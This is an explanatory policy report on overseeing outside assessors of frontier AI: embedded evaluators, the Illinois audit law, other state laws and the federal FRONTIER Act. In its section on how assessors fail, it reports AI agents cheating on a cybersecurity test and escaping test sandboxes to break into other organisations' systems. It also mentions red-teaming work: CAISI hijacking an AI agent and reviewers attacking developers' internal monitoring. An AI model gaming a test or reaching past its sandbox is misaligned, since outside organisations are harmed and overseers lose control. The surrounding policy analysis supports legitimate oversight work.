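# Overseeing the assessors of frontier AI: licensing, advisory bodies and mandatory reporting

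## Who assesses frontier AI, and why the assessors need checking

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Outside organisations test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for behaviour the developers did not intend. Some also examine how the companies run their safety work. An assessor is any outside person or body that does either kind of work.

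Oversight of assessors consists of the rules on who may assess and the public bodies that review assessors' work. For frontier AI, it is very new. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first American state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, and by September California's governor had approved two laws on auditors (MLex, 2026). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add a federal licence. Finance, medical devices, aviation and pollution control have used private assessors for much longer, and some of the oversight of those assessors failed badly.

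### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "assessment" for three activities. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit checks a developer's conduct, records and controls against a stated standard, such as a statute or the company's own published safety policy.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, reviewed the argument together with non-public material from Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could be low even if the argument for it was poor.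 METR (2026) published two versions of the review. The second covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and an appendix describes how the two versions differ.

The use of these terms is not settled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include the other two activities in the audit. Their auditor verifies a company's safety and security claims and also evaluates its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. They want the auditor to examine the whole company because testing a model in isolation can miss risks such as the developer's failure to protect it from theft.

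The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. At the top level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so no outside assessor in 2026 can promise to catch a developer that sets out to mislead it. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a bigger market for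 audits. If anything, this makes their low rating of existing audits more credible.

### Who does the work in late 2026

Governments run some of the testing themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute examine models under voluntary agreements with developers, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In June 2026 a presidential order added a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models that emphasizes cybersecurity and national security. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats the framework as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured in 2023. By September, according to MLex, the administration was facing criticism for keeping its details private.

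METR is the most visible of the non-profits. METR's *Updates* list evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and attacks on the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The teams can be surprisingly small. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring, and one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. SecureBio, another non-profit, covers biological risks.

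Commercial firms also assess frontier AI. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, has a contract with Anthropic to evaluate its models and to "red-team" them, which means trying to make them misbehave. Security firms offer penetration testing, an older service in which a company pays outsiders to try to break into its systems. No accounting firm is among the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had named by November 2026, but California's legislators evidently expect accounting firms to take part. The July 2026 version of one of the state's two bills gave the president of the California Board of Accountancy, or a designee, a seat on the commission that would write standards for AI auditors.

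### Contract, reputation and access

Where no statute applies, a developer decides which assessors get access, and a private contract sets the other terms. Brundage and colleagues note that these terms are bespoke and rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Reuters reporters saw one such contract. According to their report, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which The Indian Express carried in October 2026, certain contracts can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have fair reasons for such a clause, since evaluators who leave might take trade secrets to a rival. But readers sometimes need the information that a company counts as a trade secret to judge the risk.

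On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models from inside, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. These embedded evaluators are meant to have roughly the access of an employee, so that they can watch training, question staff and follow up on incidents, whereas an ordinary outside tester sees a finished model for a short time. On 18 September Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner and said that it would pay for the work directly, although in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. The same day more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported their minimum conditions, which were that evaluators are not owned by a frontier AI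 company, do no other significant business with one, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that it and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership dating from December 2025.

The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. METR is in the top tier of three, however, and Anthropic decides which tier each evaluator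 is in. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the bottom tier, where SecureBio began, do narrowly scoped work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under Apollo's terms, which are the most fully public, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,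 welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge because the engagements are brief, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. The last complaint is the most serious, because checking a company against its own commitments is what distinguishes an audit from an evaluation.

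Reputation keeps assessors in check in some ways that contracts do not. An assessor whose reports nobody believes has little to offer, which gives METR a reason to publish its funding policy and admit its own lapses. But reputation is a weak check when outsiders cannot see enough to tell a careful report from a careless one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. No public body is responsible for examining and settling this dispute.

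Nor did the White House create one. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
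- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The auditor's position is weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. The accord also imposes no new legal duty on anyone. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since presented its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

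### Four ways an assessor can fail

Under the client-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor that finds too much may not get the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many AI assessors are small and so especially exposed to this pressure. They also note that an assessor can depend on a developer in ways that don't involve fees, such as when its staff still hold shares in the developer from a previous job there or hope to work for it later. Refusing fees also doesn't remove an assessor's dependence on developers for access. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges free access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that lost this access would lose the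 material it works on. The best field evidence on how the source of payment affects assessors comes from pollution audits in India.

An honest assessor may also not be good enough at the job. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first believed that nobody could exploit them. On further analysis the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. A less persistent team could easily have stopped before that further analysis and reported, in good faith, that the flaws were harmless.

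There is no agreed way to tell which private assessors are persistent. Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no standard procedures or rules of conduct. They were opposing a bill on auditors at the time, so they had a motive to say this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) still identified the lack of any framework for deciding who may conduct audits, and by what standards, as the main obstacle to making them compulsory.

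Even a skilled and independent team can produce a poor assessment if it lacks access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment of AI still relies on public information and public products. Even embedded evaluators see only what the developer has agreed to show. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run, which OpenAI says is narrower than what METR had proposed. Readers can easily mistake a narrow check with a good result for a broad one, so a statement of what the assessor could not examine is almost as useful to them as the findings.

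The last kind of failure is harm from the test itself. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, a tester has to let it try in an environment isolated from the real world. In 2026 that isolation failed several times. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. An outside assessor that runs the same kind of test poses the same risk. Assessors can also be attacked themselves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

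Few rules covered who had to be told. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed their own incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. California's 2025 frontier AI statute requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the requirement does not apply to outside assessors. Under the White House accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the accord's four layers includes a warning to the organisation whose systems a test has reached. In November California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

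### When leniency pays

A little arithmetic makes the money problem precise. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that a lenient report keeps a client worth F to the assessor, that the chance of someone detecting the leniency is p, and that the assessor loses L if caught. The expected cost of leniency is p times L, so leniency pays whenever

F > p × L.

With F = $2 million and L = $10 million, the break-even value of p is 2/10, or 20%. If the assessor thinks its chance of exposure is 10%, it expects to lose $1 million and keep $2 million, so it goes easy on the client. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 million, and the assessor does better by being honest.

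F depends on how quickly the assessor can replace a lost client. Suppose the $2 million is one year's profit from the client, and that in a market with hundreds of customers the assessor would find a replacement within a year. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen customers. If a replacement takes three years to find, F rises to $6 million and the break-even chance of detection to 60%. If one other developer of the same size hears that the assessor is harsh and also stays away for three years, F reaches $12 million, which is more than L, so leniency would be profitable even if detection were certain.

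The sum leaves out conscience, which matters a good deal in a field where many people took the work because they worry about AI. It also treats L as fixed, although an assessor that depends on public trust may lose far more than $10 million when caught. Still, it shows that an overseer can raise p by looking at the assessor's work, raise L by taking away the right to practise from assessors that are caught, or lower F by having someone other than the client choose and pay the assessor.

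### The tools

Governments have a fairly standard set of instruments for this, and most real systems combine several of them.

| Tool | What it is | What it can do about assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Official permission without which an assessor may not do a given kind of work, and which the authority can withdraw | Raises L, since an assessor without a licence has no business left in that field |
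| Registration | Entry on a public list, usually with disclosures and few tests of competence | Exposes conflicts of interest; proves little about skill |
| Designation | Official recognition that an assessor meets published criteria; it may be voluntary | Gives clients and readers a mark to look for, while others may go on working without it |
| Accreditation | A formal finding, usually by a national accreditation body, that an assessor is competent for a defined task | Screens out incompetence, provided that someone can define the task |
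| Rulemaking power | Authority under a statute for an agency to write binding detailed rules | Lets the agency fix terms of access and independence, and revise them without a new statute |
| Advisory body | A standing group of outside experts whose opinions a regulator need not follow | Supplies knowledge that the regulator's own staff lack |
| Mandatory reporting | A legal duty to tell an authority about findings, conflicts or incidents | Raises p, and can cover harm from tests |
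| Re-checking | A regulator's own inspection or repetition of a sample of the assessor's work | Raises p directly |

California has chosen to register AI auditors and to designate those qualified to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum as "independent verification organisations". The FRONTIER Act uses the same term for federally licensed assessors. Brundage and colleagues would go further by creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

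Re-checking is the most direct of these tools, but it is unusually hard to do for frontier AI. A financial auditor's papers still describe the same accounts years later, whereas AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A regulator who repeats an assessor's test months later may get a different result even if neither made a mistake. To re-check properly, the regulator would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and tools, and the developer would have to keep them.

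Strict entry rules also have drawbacks. One is capture, in which an overseer's judgement bends towards the interests of those it oversees. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, co-wrote a paper in September 2026 that warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new competitors. In an interview described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she added that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless regulators have other tools. Moats are a practical worry in a field this small. If only three assessors hold a licence and every developer must hire one, an agency will hesitate to revoke a licence, and the assessors will know that. L then falls towards the price of a single contract, whatever the statute provides.

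## Illinois: compulsory audits without a licence for auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year, but the state will have no part in deciding who is qualified to audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Much of SB 315 follows earlier statutes in California and New York, but the audit requirement is new (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

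### What the auditor checks and who reads the report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of large frontier developers. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. For a company whose revenues first exceed $500 million in 2027, the duty would begin on 31 March 2028.

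The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the same section, the developer must publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Other sections cover incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so a developer could hide a serious incident from the state and still get a clean audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report such incidents.

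The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but mostly leaves the content to the developer, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make the audit more demanding. To judge whether a statement is false or misleading, an auditor may have to know what the model can do, which requires running an evaluation or at least closely reviewing someone else's. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is probably the closest existing example of this kind of work.

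The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible, since a rival or a foreign government might want to steal the files. But an auditor that cannot take notes will leave few working papers, and without them nobody can later check how it reached its conclusions. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the model, so an auditor that wants either should have it written into the contract.

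The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough power;
- the names of the people who took part in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
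- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so the auditor has a good deal of discretion over which breaches to mention.

Only the developer is sure to get the full report. It has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency), which administers the Act. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. If officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to the redacted version. Another clause exempts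 any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, although no provision requires a developer to give them one. The drafters may have been allowing for a report that surfaced in a lawsuit.

### Who oversees the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its work must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results.

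The developer applies these conditions when it hires an auditor. The operative sections of the Act give no official the power to admit auditors, rate them, inspect their work or bar bad ones, and no agency can write binding rules for them. A separate Illinois General Assembly bill, *HB4705*, offered another model, combining third-party audits with rulemaking by the Attorney General.

The penalties also fall on the developer. If it fails to have the required audit done, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million, and for up to $3 million for each later violation. The auditor faces no penalty under the Act, though general fraud and contract law still applies. So L, the assessor's loss if someone exposes a lenient report, is almost entirely reputational.

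The Attorney General could put indirect pressure on auditors by arguing that work from an unqualified or conflicted firm is not the audit that the Act requires, but the pressure would be slight. For a developer with revenues just over $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the developer thought it had a 10% chance of losing such a case, the expected penalty would be about $100,000, and fixing the problems a candid auditor found could easily cost more.

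The rules on independence have gaps as well. A developer that dislikes one year's findings can hire a different auditor the next. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic. Individual auditors who own shares in the developer seem to be eligible, as long as the report discloses the conflict.

In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a written set of rules that a professional body maintains. Frontier AI has no comparable rules, so in the Illinois requirement the phrase might refer to the habits of any competent audit, such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence for each conclusion and recording the reasoning. These habits work well for checking whether a developer published a document on time, but much less well for judging whether a safeguard against biological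 misuse is effective.

It might instead mean whatever the better AI auditors are doing in 2028. Brundage and colleagues place even the best current practice at their lowest assurance level, so on that reading an audit could satisfy the Act while relying heavily on the developer's unverified claims. A court would have to settle the meaning, which could happen only if the Attorney General sued a developer.

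### One audit, from hiring to the Attorney General's desk

Suppose a developer already counts as large when the duty begins and hires an unsuitable auditor in January 2028. The Act does not require the developer to tell the state which auditor it has chosen. The Agency might still be able to find out, because each large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with "all the information required by the Agency", and the form could ask for the auditor's name and qualifications. If the form does not ask, the developer's own lawyers are best placed to object, since they have to consider the penalty.

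If an auditor asks for internal test results and the developer refuses on the ground that they are not reasonably necessary, the Act has no procedure for settling the disagreement. One of the developer's employees who works on safety incidents and knows what is in the files could go to the Attorney General or the Agency. The Act protects such employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law. It does not clearly protect the auditor's staff, and the developer can bind the audit firm to confidentiality.

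The firm's report must describe the information it reviewed, but need not list what the firm requested and did not get. This is a serious omission, since such a list would have been the easiest sign of a weak audit for a reader to spot. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the report. The 30-day deadline for publishing runs from the day the developer receives the report, so a developer that hired its auditor in January 2028 might publish nothing until 2029.

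Outsiders get their first chance to spot a poor audit when it is published. Researchers, journalists and rival auditors can compare the audit firm's method with other firms' methods, and its findings with what METR or another evaluator has published about the same developer. They would probably notice if the methodology were only two pages long, but probably not if the main mistake in a professional-looking audit had been redacted.

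The Act requires officials to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it does not require the Attorney General or the Agency to read the redacted audit reports they receive. The Agency could presumably pay expert readers from the fees it charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the Act. From 2029 it must send the General Assembly and the governor an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act and would be a good place for a frank account of the first audits.

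If everyone misses the problem, it may be discovered only after an accident. The developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the Attorney General could then reread the earlier clean audit.

### New York, Connecticut and Ohio

New York has created an office to oversee developers but does not require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places the office in the Department of Financial Services. The office receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, publishes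 a list of large developers and, from 2028, reports each year to the governor and legislative leaders.

The office can also write rules to implement the Act, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. The final text does not require audits. Developers need only describe how they use third parties to assess risk and how far outside evaluators were involved with each model. The office could perhaps demand more detail about those evaluators, but its power to add reporting requirements probably does not allow it to order audits.

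New York dropped a provision that would have let the state's Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The most obvious power the Illinois Attorney General lacks is a similar right to see unredacted audit reports.

Connecticut approves assessors but lets developers decide whether to use them. SB 5, which became law on 27 May 2026, created a pilot programme (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*). HB 5222 then replaced the pilot with provisions that a Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis (2026) calls substantially similar. Under the replacement, *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its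 own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, and approved IVOs must report to the department every year. The commissioner can suspend or revoke approval if, for example, the verification is misleading or a verified model causes harm that exposes a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

In return for volunteering, a developer may use its verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but not when the state takes it to court. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, by the Connecticut business lobby CBIA, still lists the pilot among the group's concerns about uncertainty for developers. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 until March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, after only 15 months.

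Ohio's HB 628 would go further in both reward and punishment. A verified developer would enjoy a presumption against liability, which an injured person could overcome only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer's misconduct had caused the injury (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The Attorney General would license IVOs and would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest. An advisory council could take over the licensing, and its members could not join an IVO or an AI developer for a year after leaving the council. Although Ohio calls the approval a licence, it amounts to a designation, because nobody would need one to assess AI.

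The Attorney General would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was licensed to prevent, although the bill allows a chance to fix the problem first. This raises L sharply, even for careful assessors. An IVO might respond by refusing difficult models, or by disputing that a model it verified caused the harm. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page still showed the bill in committee in May 2026.

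| State | Must developers hire an assessor? | Who approves assessors? | Who can remove them? | Who writes rules for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| New York | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; the new office writes rules for developers |
| Connecticut | No | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Commissioner of Consumer Protection | The statute sets conditions, and applicants propose their own standards |
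| Ohio (bill) | No | Attorney General or advisory council | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### Whether mandates or standards should come first

The argument for requiring audits before licensing auditors is that a fixed start date breaks a deadlock. Few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors and no agreed standards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build up expertise. Once several reports are public, auditors can copy each other's better methods, critics can ask why one firm examined something that another ignored, and whoever eventually writes the standards can learn from real audits.

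The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. That is a fair argument for safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether audits should be compulsory before there are approved auditors.

But early demand can also entrench bad work. The few companies that need an audit would all prefer an easy one, and a firm that wants their business can offer it at little risk. If several firms do, later auditors may cite their leniency as "best practice". The developers, meanwhile, can tell customers and legislators that they have passed an independent audit under state law. Because the law requires the audit, readers may well assume that Illinois vouches for the auditor, which they would not assume about a voluntary review.

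Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model and testified for the Ohio bill, favours the opposite order. In its account of the Connecticut pilot, the state sets safety goals, approved experts work out how to test for them, and companies volunteer because verification helps them in court. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but it is still promoting its own idea. The statute is looser than Fathom's account, since applicants draft the definitions of acceptable risk and the state decides only whether to approve them. A voluntary scheme also has the weakness that developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join.

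For that reason, the mandate is probably the better place to start. But the case for it depends on someone improving the standards as experience builds up, and SB 315 makes nobody responsible for that. Illinois could have kept the same timetable and still let the Attorney General read the full reports and write rules for auditors. Stricter oversight is most likely to come from outside Illinois. The Act lets developers comply through a federal law with audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own, and the FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed it.

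## The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence for AI verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put a federal official in charge of granting and revoking licences to assess the largest AI developers. Illinois, by contrast, leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan is already rewriting it, but it is the most detailed federal plan so far for licensing AI assessors.

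### Two tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier developer by the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Outside assessment depends on a developer's revenues and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. A "large" developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

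A developer has to meet both conditions, so a company that spent $20 billion on training before it sold anything would be in neither tier, however dangerous its model. The agency in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with half the computing power, the law might no longer cover the model, and only Congress could change that.

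Large developers would need a yearly audit. Very large developers would need the audit too, plus continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO.

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
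| Who may do it | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At the IVO's discretion, but with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the full report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| When the duty begins | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client |

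The audit clause copies much of its wording from Illinois and has the same main gap, which is that no official would approve or remove the auditors. It improves on Illinois in other ways. The agency would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not make its audit easy by promising little. The auditor could also question staff and examine systems. One clause entitles officials only to a redacted audit report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the agency the unredacted version. The drafters probably need to choose between them.

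The start date for IVOs is a weakness. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December. If the first licence took another six months, developers could wait until the middle of 2029 to hire an IVO. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an administration that disliked the scheme could stall it by licensing nobody.

### Who would get a licence

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue the licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to take public comments on a draft of the detailed rules and write the final version.

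An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will recommend and check corrections, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan would also have to list its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

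An IVO that is paid by AI developers cannot be wholly independent of the industry, so the rules would have to set a limit on that dependence. Accenture would presumably struggle to qualify because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. METR takes no fees from developers, but it would need either fees or much larger donations to do this work every six months. The Under Secretary would also have to decide whether METR's free access to models counts against it. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. The bill itself requires only one outside check on those self-audits, a yearly Government Accountability Office report to Congress on the IVO market, including how independent IVOs are.

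The bill judges an applicant's skill from a written plan. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and a plan would not have shown whether the team would keep looking. A better test would give each applicant a model in which the government had planted a flaw, and check whether the applicant found it. The bill does not require such a test, but the Under Secretary could add one by rule.

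IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it. This suits the current field, because a large firm could hold the licence and bring in a specialist such as SecureBio for biological risks.

### What counts as acceptable risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which the model does one of several things listed in the bill, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

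This is a cost-benefit test with no upper limit on risk. Suppose an IVO estimates a model's benefits at $50 billion and the damage from a catastrophe it might cause at $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the catastrophe is below 5%. If the IVO estimates the benefits at $200 billion, the model passes at any chance below 20%, which hardly anyone would call safe. Experts in AI testing have no special skill at estimating economic benefits, and developers can always offer an optimistic forecast. Two honest IVOs could assess the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions because their sales forecasts for the next year differed.

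The Under Secretary could narrow the range by setting minimum requirements for assessments, such as how IVOs must count benefits. Without such a rule, an IVO could most easily please a client by accepting the client's forecast, and it would be very hard to prove that doing so was dishonest.

### From a critical report to an emergency order

The IVO has a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer may impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Over 90 days, that could reach $90 million, about 5% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as very large. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million in total.

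Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate. The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it first. The developer must tell the IVO by 15 March what it will do, and the IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. The developer has until 31 March to send the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion and to publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials who think the redactions are too broad can ask for a review, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the full report with its supporting material.

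If the IVO's opinion is that the developer's plan falls short, the bill's section on IVOs does not expressly require the developer to do anything more. Its penalties apply to failures such as refusing access or missing a deadline. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment and write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to developers or to IVOs.

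If the IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

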